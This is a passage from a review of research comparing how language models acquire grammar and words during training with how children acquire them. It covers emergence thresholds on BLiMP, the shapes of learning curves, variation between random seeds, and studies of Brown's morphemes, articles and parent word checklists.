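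A correlation of 0.9 between two models' accuracies on the 67 sets at matched checkpoints does not guarantee that the models reach a fixed threshold in the same order. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points across the sets, predicting one model's scores from the other's leaves a typical error of 25 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 11 points. Where accuracy rises slowly from 75% to 85% over a long stretch of training, an 11-point difference can move the point in training at which it passes 80% from one end of that stretch to the other. Liu and colleagues found a lower average correlation of 0.81, but it is more useful for a comparison with children because it compares the order in which models reach fixed accuracies.

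### How the criterion changes the order

Researchers can count a skill as learned when it reaches an absolute threshold, such as 80% accuracy, or a relative one, such as 90% of the model's final accuracy on that skill. The two can give opposite orders. Suppose skill A ends at 95% and skill B at 60%. A meets the 80% threshold and B doesn't, but B could reach 90% of its final accuracy before A does.

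| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A (%) | 50 | 58 | 72 | 83 | 90 | 95 |
| Skill B (%) | 50 | 55 | 57 | 59 | 60 | 60 |

The relative threshold for skill A is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5%, which it reaches at checkpoint 5. The relative threshold for skill B is 0.9 × 60 = 54%, which it reaches at checkpoint 2, so skill B comes first. With a fixed threshold of 80%, skill A emerges at checkpoint 4 and skill B never does.

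Part of the problem is that guessing gives 50% accuracy, so skill B starts with most of the accuracy it needs. A fairer relative threshold would require 90% of the improvement over chance. Skill A would then need 90.5%, which it reaches at checkpoint 6, and skill B would need 59%, which it reaches at checkpoint 4. Skill B still comes first because the relative threshold measures when a skill stops improving, even if its accuracy is still low.

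The choice between a fixed threshold and a share of the final score matters less for children. Nearly all of them end up using plural -s correctly almost every time, so 90% correct and 90% of the final level are nearly the same. Models' final scores vary much more. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) lists results for Llama-3 70B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The model averages 84% on BLiMP but scores only 64% on a set that tests where "only" permits words like "ever", and 50% on one of the island sets. With a fixed threshold of 80%, these two skills have no emergence time, even in a model trained on 50 times as much text as Pythia.

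Choosing a different fixed threshold can also change the order. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained a 60-million-parameter model on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested it every 100 steps. The table shows the step at which one training run reached each of three thresholds on five BLiMP sets.

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 70% | 80% | 90% |
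|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond is selling this sketch. | Raymond is selling this sketches. | 500 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Paula references Robert. | Paula reference Robert. | 600 | 600 | 1,300 |
| The students perform. | The student perform. | 700 | 800 | Never |
| The mushroom went bad. | The mushroom gone bad. | 500 | 800 | Never |
| There is soon to be a cat existing. | (the same, with "willing" in place of "soon") | 800 | 1,400 | Never |

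Agreement between "this" and its noun ties for first at the 70% threshold, comes fourth at 80% and second at 90%. Only the "there" sentences keep the same position at all three thresholds, and no other set reaches any threshold later than they do.

The measured emergence time of a grammatical rule also depends on the test sentences. The table gives times for pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", never appeared word for word in the training text. When the phrase had appeared, accuracy reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps earlier, depending on the set and the run. This difference can be large, since training lasted only 2,000 steps.

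Many sets have no useful date. Of the 67 sets, 27 never reached 80% in this short training, and 19 already averaged at least 70% over the first three checkpoints. Muckatira and colleagues could observe a clear rise in only the remaining 21, so an acquisition order based on such sets covers less than a third of BLiMP.

### Scores that fall or fluctuate

Dating a skill by the first checkpoint above a threshold works well if accuracy rises and then stays high. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, examined how often this happens. They trained four small Llama-type models with 3 or 11 million parameters on 10 or 100 million tokens, and added six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each model at 19 checkpoints during one pass through the training text, ten of them in the first 10%. This gave one learning curve for each model and BLiMP set, 268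 for the Llama models and 402 for Pythia.

| Shape | What happens to accuracy | Llama | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Rises quickly at first, then levels off | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| S-shaped | Stays flat, rises quickly, then levels off | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| U-shaped | Starts at a medium level, dips, then recovers and levels off | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Stable | Hardly changes | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Ill-behaved | Falls without recovering, or never settles | 27.2% | 22.4% |

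Bunzeck and Zarrieß assigned the shapes by eye, using fitted curves as a guide, so the exact percentages are somewhat subjective. The ill-behaved group includes curves that peak and then decline, that dip and settle at a lower level, or that keep jumping up and down. Such curves were less common in the larger Pythia models, at 15 to 20%.

A curve that stays at 20% counts as stable, and so as well-behaved, even though the model consistently prefers the ungrammatical sentence. The ill-behaved share therefore does not measure how much grammar models fail to learn. Early learning can also go undetected in a stable curve. Pythia's ten early checkpoints are about 3 billion tokens apart on average, so a skill the model acquires within the first billion tokens may look as if it had been there all along.

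Emergence times are misleading when accuracy later declines. In the model that Muckatira and colleagues trained, accuracy on a set about phrases such as "at least" peaked at 93.5% but averaged only 64% over the last 400 steps. The model acquired this skill by a fixed threshold of 80%, though its final score suggests that it barely did. Brown's rule of three successive samples guards against counting such brief success as acquisition, and a similar rule for checkpoints would help with models.

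Other failures begin early and persist. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and compared the perplexity of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the first and last 30% of its checkpoints. The model favoured the grammatical sentences in both periods for 34 sets of sentences, and only in the later period for 9. For the other 24, it favoured the ungrammatical sentences in both periods. No set switched from favouring grammatical sentences to favouring ungrammatical ones, which seems to conflict with the declining curves in the other studies. But averaging over nearly a third of the checkpoints could hide a brief early success, and accuracy on a set can fall without the average preference reversing.

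Averages can also hide learning. Researchers often average BLiMP's test sets into one curve for each of its 12 broad phenomena. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that accuracy rises together across the sets on determiner–noun agreement, so their average is informative. For subject–verb agreement, accuracy rises on some sets and falls on others, sometimes in near mirror image, especially in small models. The average then stays almost flat even though the model is changing a great deal. Choshen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on word-form sets improved together, to a median of 85%, while sets on syntax showed no typical curve. It is therefore more meaningful to ask when a model learns a particular construction than when it learns "syntax".

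### Differences between training runs

A single training run can be unusual, so researchers repeat training with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine random choices such as the model's starting values and the order of the training text. Evanson and colleagues found that models with different seeds tended to acquire grammatical skills in a similar order.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection for such comparisons. It adds 45 training runs to Pythia, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. The runs were mostly consistent. Models began to learn gender agreement, as in "Katherine can't help herself", between steps 100 and 1,000, or roughly 200 million to 2 billion tokens. Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, became unstable during training,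 and their accuracy dropped suddenly. A researcher who had trained only one of these two models would have drawn the wrong conclusions about that size.

Models with similar average scores can still give different answers. On multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong answers. High agreement early in training is therefore weak evidence of shared learning. The same could be true on BLiMP, where models share an early preference for frequent words.

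Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in models' next-token probabilities. Models with different seeds started out alike, with nearly uniform predictions, and quickly became more similar. They then diverged sharply, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. Models converged faster and more reliably on function words such as "the" and "of" than on content words. This is encouraging for studies of grammar, because grammar depends heavily on function words.

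The most direct figures for grammar come from *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which tests models on nouns that name actions, as in "the destruction of the city". For each condition, the study converts accuracy to a learning score between 0 and 1 and takes the gap between the highest and lowest scores among three seeds. The gap averaged 0.061, or about 3 percentage points of accuracy for a skill well above chance. In a tenth of the conditions, it exceeded 0.16, or about 8 points. The conversion shrinks differences at or below chance, so these figures understate how much the seeds differ on skills the models have not learned.

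Small differences in accuracy can still reverse an order. In the run in the thresholds table above, agreement between "this" and its noun reached 80% at step 1,000, later than three of the other four skills. Muckatira and colleagues also trained the same model with two other seeds, and the median for this skill across the three runs was step 700, earlier than three of the other four. When skills emerge close together, their order in one run is weak evidence of the order in which the model generally learns them.

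### Word statistics as a common cause

Models with different designs may develop alike because they all learn the same statistics from text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this idea on 1,418 checkpoints of transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Pythia, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. For a fair comparison, they trained 18 models themselves, six of each design, on the same text in the same order.

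The researchers collected tens of thousands of words in natural sentences and tried to predict the probability that each model gave to each word. They used only three properties:

log *p*(model) ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁ log *p*(word) + *b*₂ log *p*(word | previous four words) + *b*₃ similarity

The first property is the word's overall frequency. The second is its 5-gram probability, based on how often it follows the previous four words in a large text collection. The third is how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words, according to a separate model of word meaning. The weights *b* measure how strongly a checkpoint's predictions follow each property.

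All the models went through the same three phases. First, the weights of frequency and similarity rose. Then the weight of frequency fell while the weight of 5-gram probability rose sharply. Finally, the weights began to settle. In a separate analysis, the models' predictions matched single-word frequencies most closely at first, then two-word sequences, then longer ones. At every step from step 80 onwards, the 18 specially trained models correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher, even across designs.

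The three properties explained 86 to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions at their peak, which came early in training, when the models relied most on word frequency. This share then fell, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but it never dropped below half.

The remaining 2% of the variation could still reflect grammar. Most of the variation comes from the very large difference in probability between common and rare words, whereas a model's score on a minimal pair can depend on a tiny difference. The result also does not show that models calculate these statistics internally, since the predictions of a model that had learned grammar would often match them too.

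In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) reached similar conclusions from five training runs and a million tokens of unseen text. Predictions of individual tokens often improved or worsened suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent between runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. They also began with predictions like those of n-gram models and refined them later.

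Together with the early success of models that ignore word order, these findings suggest that models resemble each other because they all have to predict the next word, and short, frequent patterns are the quickest way to improve. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task may matter more than a model's design. If so, agreement among models is weak evidence that children, who learn under different conditions, would follow the same order. Models also entered the phases at different times. Larger Pythia models usually entered them earlier, but among the GPT-2 models the smaller ones did.

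### Word forms and word meanings

Models may also share a broader order, learning grammatical form before meaning. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues claim this after tracking both in Pythia and OLMo 3. Their test of word forms has only about 30 short items like "I love books". Each item ends with a full stop or a closing word, because "I love book" could otherwise be the start of "I love book clubs". In Pythia, the preference for correct forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, by which point the models made the correct form roughly 30 times as probable as the wrong one.

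With so few items, a single word can change the result. Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters preferred "Smiles indicate happiness" to "Smiles indicate happy", but the one with 6.9 billion did not. All the models failed on "This book is mine", apparently because "is my" is much more common than "is mine".

To track meaning, the researchers compared each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, at each checkpoint with its embedding at the end of training. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. In Pythia, the similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion. The researchers conclude that models master word forms before word meanings.

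The measure is too weak to support this conclusion. By definition, every embedding has a similarity of 1 to its final position at the last checkpoint, whether or not the model has learned what the word means. A model could also learn a word's meaning early while the word's embedding kept moving. If all the embeddings rotated together, for example, the relations between words would stay the same, but each embedding's similarity to its final position would change.

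The training schedule may also determine when embeddings settle. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, during training, so everything inside the model changes less towards the end. Van der Wal and colleagues found that changes in Pythia's internal representations of linguistic information roughly followed the learning rate. The timing in OLMo 3 also fits this explanation. Its embeddings levelled off at about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion tokens, and Pythia's after 100 billion of 300 billion, so both settled about a third of the way through training, even though OLMo 3 trained on about twenty times as much text. However, word forms also levelled off later in OLMo 3 than in Pythia, at 10 to 100 billion tokens, so the schedule may not be the only reason its embeddings settled later.

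*CxMP* provides a better test because it uses minimal pairs to score both form and the meaning of grammatical constructions. OLMo 2's scores on BLiMP, which tests form, had almost stopped rising by 50 billion tokens, but its scores on the meaning of constructions continued to improve. This suggests that form comes first, although the meaning test may simply be harder.

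## Direct comparisons of models with children's grammar

Few studies directly compare a model's development with children's, and their results differ. GPT-2 models learn three sentence types in the same order as Hebrew-speaking children. But a small Pythia model and English-speaking children start with opposite patterns in their use of the articles "the" and "a". No published study appears to have tested a neural language model's checkpoints against Brown's full order of 14 morphemes.

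Comparing models with children directly is difficult partly because young children cannot reliably judge sentences. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) point out in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* that there are therefore no child scores to compare with a model's scores on minimal pairs.

### Three sentence types in 48 models

Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2, each with a different random seed, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested every copy on 96 sets of minimal pairs. Most sets came from BLiMP, 13 came from Zorro, which uses words common in speech to children, and the rest tested subject–verb agreement. By the end of training, all 48 copies scored above chance on 64 of the sets. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above chance on 93.

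The researchers ranked the 64 sets for each model by the training step at which it reached 90% of its final accuracy on a set. The rankings correlated at 0.743 on average between pairs of models. None of 1,000 shuffles produced a correlation that high, so the models learn the sets in a similar order.

The researchers switched to a fixed threshold of 55% accuracy for the comparison with children. Only three of the 11 phenomena in the children's data matched well with any of the models' tests.

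| Stage | What the child has to produce | What the model has to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple subject–verb sentence | The correct verb form in a simple sentence |
| 2 | A question with a word such as "what" | The correct verb form in such a question |
| 3 | A relative clause | The correct verb form across an object relative clause |

In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy passed 55% in the order 1, 2, 3.

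The switch of threshold matters because the relative threshold gives a different order. With that threshold, simple agreement was among the last of the 64 sets the models learned, and a set on long-distance questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues report this and doubt the relative threshold because it can make skills with low final scores look early. However, the correlation of 0.743 depends on the same threshold, and it may partly reflect which sets end with low scores, since these are likely to be much the same from seed to seed. The order that the models were shown to share is therefore different from the one that matches children's.

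### How much a match on three items is worth

Because the models share an order, their 46 matches provide little more evidence than one match would. If GPT-2 follows the human order, nearly every seed should match. If Wikipedia text instead gives GPT-2 a fixed order unrelated to the human one, there is a one-in-six chance that it happens to be the children's order, in which case nearly every seed should also match. The result therefore favours the hypothesis that GPT-2 follows the human order by about six to one, and training another thousand seeds would not change those odds.

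Adding structures is much more effective. The table shows how often a single random order would match, either exactly or with at most one adjacent pair swapped.

| Structures compared | Possible orders | Chance of an exact match | Chance with at most one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 24 |

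The row for two structures is relevant because the most certain part of the human order is that children learn questions before relative clauses. The models had a 50% chance of matching that order by luck.

Comparing languages would also help. Vázquez Martínez and Yang note that children learning Italian or Mandarin use grammatical subjects as adults do at around age two, whereas children learning English take until about four. English-speaking children also spend years making errors like "He eat cookies", which Spanish-speaking children rarely make. If models trained on each language reproduced these differences, luck or the model's design would be unlikely to explain the match. Evanson and colleagues used one model design and one English text, and compared the results with children learning Hebrew.

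### Agreement as a stand-in for structure

The models never had to produce any of these structures, so the comparison uses subject–verb agreement as a stand-in for each. This is an awkward choice for English because children produce simple sentences long before they reliably add third person -s, so an agreement test would place even their first stage too late.

Models can also take a shortcut on agreement by matching the verb to the nearest noun. This works for "The cat of the lady is hungry", where both nouns are singular, but fails for "The cat of the ladies is hungry". Evanson and colleagues call the first kind of sentence congruent and the second incongruent, and scored them separately. The models never rose above chance on incongruent sentences with relative clauses, but they could still pass the test overall. For example, if there are equally many pairs of each kind, a model that gets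 62% of congruent pairs and 50% of incongruent pairs right averages 56%, just over the threshold. Evanson and colleagues accept that shortcuts probably explain the models' success at stage three.

Stage two is doubtful too. The researchers tested it with sentences like the one about the cat, which contain no question, and they describe accuracy on the incongruent ones as barely reaching chance. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models learned the syntax of this stage. The models' early bias towards plural verbs also disappeared on simple sentences but lasted throughout training on the other two types.

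The 46 matches therefore support a narrower claim, that GPT-2 improves at agreement in simple sentences before it improves in more complicated ones. The larger GPT-2 scored above 75% on incongruent sentences, so more training text may remove the reliance on shortcuts. But the researchers tested it only after training, so the order in which it learned the three structures is unknown.

### Perplexity on Italian sentences

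Rossi and colleagues covered many more structures. They wrote 8,900 grammatical Italian sentences, 100 for each of 89 variants of 17 sentence types, and measured how well four models predicted them. Two were small GPT-2 models: a BabyLM challenge baseline and NeTS-3M, which was trained only on 3 million tokens of child-directed speech. The others were GePpeTto, with 117 million parameters, and Minerva, with 7 billion. The researchers reasoned that if a model develops like a child, it should have higher perplexity on the structures that children acquire later.

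Average perplexity rose across the three Growing Trees stages in every model, for example from 32 to 41 to 49 in Minerva. However, these figures come from the log-probabilities of sentences, which add up as a sentence gets longer, and the later stages contain longer sentences. Stage 1 includes "Corri!" ("Run!"), while stage 3 includes "Il cavallo vede che la mucca beve l'acqua" ("The horse sees that the cow drinks the water").

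Rossi and colleagues therefore ran regressions that controlled for sentence length. Sorting the sentences into the three Growing Trees stages improved the predictions for all four models, while sorting them into the two Neo-Emergentist stages did not improve the predictions for any. They conclude that Growing Trees describes the models better.

The regressions test whether the three stages differ, but not whether difficulty rises from stage 1 to stage 3. The gaps between the stages give some indication of the order, because the largest of the three must be between the easiest and hardest stages, so the remaining stage is in the middle.

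| Model | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 2 and 3 | Gap between 1 and 3 | Stage in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM baseline | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 2 |
| NeTS-3M | 6.71 | 2.80 | 3.91 | 3 |
| GePpeTto | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Minerva | 0.93 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 1 |

Once length is taken into account, stage 2 is the middle stage in difficulty for only two of the models, and for both the gap between stages 2 and 3 is not statistically significant. All three gaps between stages are significant only for NeTS-3M, where the middle stage is stage 3. The Growing Trees stages help predict how difficult a sentence is for a model, but these results do not show that difficulty increases in the order in which children acquire the stages.

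Some sentence types also go against the human order. "Why" questions belong to stage 3, yet all four models had a low perplexity on them, about 30. Perplexity was higher, about 52, for simple transitive sentences, which belong to stage 1. One possible reason is that the Italian word for "why", "perché", also means "because" and is therefore very common.

Even a perfect ranking would not show when a model learned each structure. The sentences are not paired with ungrammatical versions, so differences in wording and content affect their perplexity too. A finished model's score also does not show when the model reached it. Suppose perplexity on one structure falls from 90 to 60 early in training and stays there, while perplexity on another falls slowly from 50 to 40 throughout training. The second structure looks easier at the end, although the model finished learning it later.

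Rossi and colleagues could follow only NeTS-3M during training, because they had not controlled the other models' training. They tested it after each of ten epochs, or passes through its training text.

| Epoch | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| 10 | 40.7 | 61.1 | 62.3 |

The ranking of the stages was the same after every epoch, so it doesn't show the order in which the model learned them. The pace of improvement is more informative because it compares results on the same sentences over time, so sentence length can't distort it. Of the improvement on stage 1 between the first and last epochs, 89% had occurred by epoch 4, compared with 64% for stage 2 and 66% for stage 3. This suggests that performance on simple sentences settled first, and that the model then improved on questions and relative clauses together. However,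 this was only one training run, and the first test came after 3 million tokens, so any earlier learning was not measured.

The same run weakens the case against the Neo-Emergentist account. That account's two stages significantly predicted perplexity in eight of the ten epochs, including the first seven, though always less strongly than the Growing Trees stages did.

### When GPT-2 begins to tell structures apart

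In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for the point in training when a model's predictions for two contexts begin to differ. The next word is likely to be a recipient, such as "family", after "gave it to the", and a place, such as "airport", after "went to the". A model that has not learned the difference between the verbs will make similar predictions after both phrases.

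To measure the difference, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(*A*, *B*) = ½ Σ *A*(*x*) log₂ [*A*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *B*(*x*) log₂ [*B*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)]

Here *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) are the probabilities of the next token *x* in the two contexts, and *M*(*x*) is their average. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For example, if "family" and "airport" were the only possible continuations, and the model gave "family" a probability of 80% after "gave it to the" and 20% after "went to the", the divergence would be 0.28.

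Jian and Manning applied the measure to 450 checkpoints of a small GPT-2 trained on web text for 400,000 steps. The table shows when the predictions began to diverge.

| Contrast | Example contexts | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that need an object and verbs that cannot take one | "The truck hadn't astounded" / "The truck hadn't fallen" | Before step 100 |
| Classes of verb | "gave it to the" / "went to the" | After step 100 |
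| Relative clauses with verbs like "speak" | "The person that Optimus spoke with" / "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with" | Step 950 (median) |
| Relative clauses with verbs like "sell" | "The person that they sold the land to" / "The person thinks that they sold the land to" | Step 1,900 (median) |

The contrasts appeared in the same order in three runs with different seeds. Jian and Manning consider this order consistent with theories such as Growing Trees, in which complex structures build on simpler ones, but they tested no children. Their contrasts fit the children's stages only loosely, since the first two both concern verbs in simple sentences and none concerns questions. The results match the human order only in that relative clauses come last, which would happen by chance one time in three if the two relative clause tests count as one structure.

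The distance between words could also explain the order. In the first contrast, the verb comes immediately before the word that the model has to predict, while in the second, a few words separate them. In the relative clauses, the model has to use a clue near the start of the sentence. That clue is further from the predicted word in the "sell" sentences, which the model learned later, than in the "speak" sentences. Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions match two-word sequences before longer ones, so a model might show this order because it learns to use nearby words first. Jian and Manning note that differences in frequency could also produce the order.

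A divergence also doesn't show which difference between the contexts the model is responding to. The model seemed to distinguish relative clauses from other sentences at the very start of training because it was responding to the word "thinks", which appeared in only one of the two contexts. When the researchers alternated "thinks" with eight other verbs, such as "believes" and "claims", the early effect shrank.

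Jian and Manning were mainly interested in a different dispute, over whether children first learn how individual verbs behave and generalise later, or learn general patterns from the start. In GPT-2, differences between classes of verb appeared at the same time as differences within a class, or about 50 training steps earlier. In a simple model that only counted which words occur near each verb, differences within a class appeared first. This suggests that GPT-2 learns general patterns early in training, at least for these verbs.

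### Sequential or parallel learning

Evanson and colleagues describe GPT-2's learning as parallel, because 95% of the tests were improving within the first 300 steps, including those the models took longest to learn. Jian and Manning describe it as sequential, because each contrast stayed near zero until its own starting point.

The two papers use "sequential" differently. Evanson and colleagues mean that a model does not start learning a complex skill until it has mastered the simpler ones, while Jian and Manning mean only that skills start at different times. Jian and Manning's model does not meet the stricter definition, because the divergence between verbs like "give" and verbs like "go" kept growing until step 3,000, long after the model began to learn the first relative clauses at step 950. Both papers therefore found that the learning of different structures overlaps, and their findings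 differ only on how early models start learning the difficult ones.

The measures could produce this disagreement even if the models learned in the same way. In the example with two continuations, a model might give "family" a probability of 52% after "gave it to the" and 48% after "went to the". The right word would then be more probable in both contexts, so the model would score 100% on a test of preference, but the divergence would be only about 0.001. Jian and Manning dated the start of learning for relative clauses by a lasting rise of 0.01 in divergence, so they would not yet count this as learning. A small difference in probability can therefore produce high accuracy if it is consistent, even while the divergence remains low.

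The models' early bias towards plural verbs may also explain some of the improvement that Evanson and colleagues observed, since it raises accuracy wherever the plural is correct, whether or not the sentence contains a relative clause.

The training steps also differ in size. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues report that the GPT-2 models Jian and Manning used were trained on 209 billion tokens, which works out to about 520,000 per step. Evanson and colleagues' steps contained about 8,000 tokens, so their first 300 steps covered 2.5 million tokens, fewer than Jian and Manning's model processed in five steps. Comparing by tokens is also imperfect, because a model adjusts its parameters once per step however much text the step contains. Testing the same checkpoints with both studies' measures would avoid this problem and show how much of the disagreement remains.

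It is unclear which pattern a model would need to show to resemble a child. Growing Trees describes distinct stages, but the evidence for them is whether a structure appears in a child's speech. As Evanson and colleagues point out, a skill that develops gradually from the beginning can cross a threshold at the same moment as one that starts late.

### Articles and Brown's other morphemes

Articles, which come eighth in Brown's order, have received more direct comparison than the other morphemes. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* (La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, 2025) compared the speech of four children, starting at 18 months, with the output of the 70-million-parameter Pythia at 15 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model continued 100 lines of a parent's speech for up to 20 tokens each, always taking the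 most probable token. The researchers then counted how often the children and the model used "the", used "a" or "an", or left out a necessary article.

The children used "a" more than "the" at first and often left articles out. The model used only "the" at first and never left an article out. Both ended up using the two articles about equally often.

The model's starting point is weak evidence about grammar. At step 128, the earliest checkpoint in the comparison, its typical output was "and the, and the the the", and it never used an article correctly. "The" is about twice as common as "a" in English, so a model that has learned little besides word frequency will repeat it, especially if the most probable token is always chosen. La Fiandra and colleagues therefore advise caution. The children's behaviour is more revealing, because frequency should have favoured "the" for them too. The researchers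 suggest that "the" is harder to understand, since it requires knowing which particular thing the speaker means.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang found a way to test models and children in the same contexts. They took recordings of 12 English-speaking children aged two to three and found the places where a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun. They gave each model the conversation up to that point and measured how probable it made each article in the child's sentence. They tested 45 finished models in this way, using two measures:

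- **Overlap** is the share of nouns that appear with both articles. The researchers compared it with the share they would expect from a speaker who combines articles and nouns freely, instead of repeating memorised phrases.
- **Switching** is how often a speaker changes the article when picking up a noun that the other person has just used. A child who hears "I'll make you a gate" and answers "Found a gate" has kept the article. One who hears "Have you ever had an itch?" and answers "That's the itch over there" has switched.

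The children passed both tests. They switched 23% of the time, close to the 22% in conversations between adults. Thirty of the 45 models passed the overlap test, including several trained on 10 million words, an amount comparable to the children's input. Two of the 10-million-word models switched about 43% of the time, which suggests they had learned to combine articles with nouns but not when to use each article in conversation. Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion.

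Passing is a lenient standard because it means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference across 12 children. The study also used finished models, so it cannot show when either skill emerges during training. It does show that children have both skills by the age of three, while models with similar amounts of input have at most the first. One model chose the same article as the child 90% of the time and still failed the switching test, so judging models by a threshold like Brown's may overestimate what they have learned.

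There is also some evidence of similar timing. *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations* (2024) followed 64 English-learning children and a computational model, and found parallels in when they began to produce new combinations of articles and nouns. The researchers knew the model's input, so they could be sure that its combinations were new. Vázquez Martínez and Yang object that researchers cannot be sure of this for the children, who may have heard the same combinations when nobody was recording.

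Studies that cover more of Brown's list have not tested neural language models. Marcheva, Biberauer and Sun (2025), in *Functional category induction with theory-neutral cognitive biases*, used all 14 morphemes, but their learner was a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that sorts words and endings into categories. They imposed the order themselves by presenting examples of one morpheme at a time. Orders that respected Brown's stages led to a significantly better fit to the text than orders that did not. This suggests that Brown's order may be useful for learning, but not that a model would follow it unprompted. Without the researchers' other aids, Brown's order did not improve accuracy, which was 31%, against 32% for the basic model.

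*The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) did not set the order in which its learner acquired English morphemes, and the resulting order agreed well with the one Brown found in children. However, the learner is a program that searches for rules rather than a language model. The English test also covered only three items, the plural, the past tense and -ing, so the match is weak evidence.

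Shirin Abkenar and colleagues come closer to the necessary test. Their short items for Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo include several of Brown's morphemes, such as "I am going" against "I am go" and "He sees you" against "He see you". But they report the average over all their items, and do not rank the morphemes or compare the results with children's. The two smallest Pythia models they tested failed to learn "He sees you", which resembles child speech in that third person -s also comes late in Brown's order. However, this is a single sentence, and the researchers suspect that the models had seen "Does he see you?" more often.

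A full test would need many sentences with and without each of the 14 morphemes, and a rule for deciding when a model has learned a morpheme. Vázquez Martínez and Yang's method could be used to draw the sentences from children's conversations. With 14 morphemes, a rank correlation of about 0.54 or stronger, in either direction, would arise by chance one time in twenty. A clear match in one model would therefore be stronger evidence of a shared order than 46 matches on three sentence types.

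## Comparisons of word learning, where the human data are richer

Parents' reports show when children start to say each of hundreds of words, so researchers can compare models with children on far more items than the three sentence types available for grammar. Models trained only on text learn words in an order quite unlike children's. They learn frequent words first, whereas many of children's first words are greetings, sounds, and names for people and things.

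### Parent checklists

The reports come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. *Wordbank* (Frank, Braginsky and colleagues, 2016) introduced an open database that pools these checklists from many research groups. The database passed 100,000 completed checklists in February 2024 (Wordbank, *New languages!*, 2024). Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (*Consistency and Variability in Children’s Word Learning Across Languages*, 2019) used reports on more than 32,000 children to estimate when children learn roughly 400 words in each of ten languages. Largely the same properties of words predicted the order in which children learned them in every language.

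Checklists can capture rare words that a child knows but doesn't happen to say while being recorded. But parents can over- or underestimate what their child says, and Frank and colleagues warn that the designers never intended a single tick to prove that a child knows a word. Averaging over many children reduces random errors, but not biases that most parents share.

Word learning allows a much stronger test than Brown's 14 morphemes because there are many more words to compare. With 600 words, a rank correlation of 0.08 is enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, while 14 morphemes require 0.54. A comparison of 600 words can therefore also show that models and children do not share an order.

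### Dating a word

A word's age of acquisition in children is usually the age at which half of them say it. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, calculate it by fitting a curve to the share of children who say the word at each age:

log-odds of saying the word = *a* + *b* × age

The log-odds are zero when the share is 50%, so the age of acquisition is −*a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is −8 and *b* is 0.4 per month, the age is 20 months. On that curve, the share is 17% at 16 months and 83% at 24 months.

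Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, worked out an equivalent for models. For each word, they averaged the model's surprisal (−log₂ of the probability it gives the word) over up to 512 occurrences in unseen text. They repeated this at about 200 checkpoints and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from random guessing to the lowest value the model reached for that word.

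For the word "for" in one of their models, guessing gives a surprisal of 14.9 bits, and the lowest surprisal the model reached was 4.4 bits. The cut-off is halfway between the two, at 9.65 bits, or a probability of about one in 800. This threshold is relative because it depends on how well the model eventually predicts the word. The children's criterion is absolute and describes a population, while the model's describes one training run.

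### Frequency in models and concreteness in children

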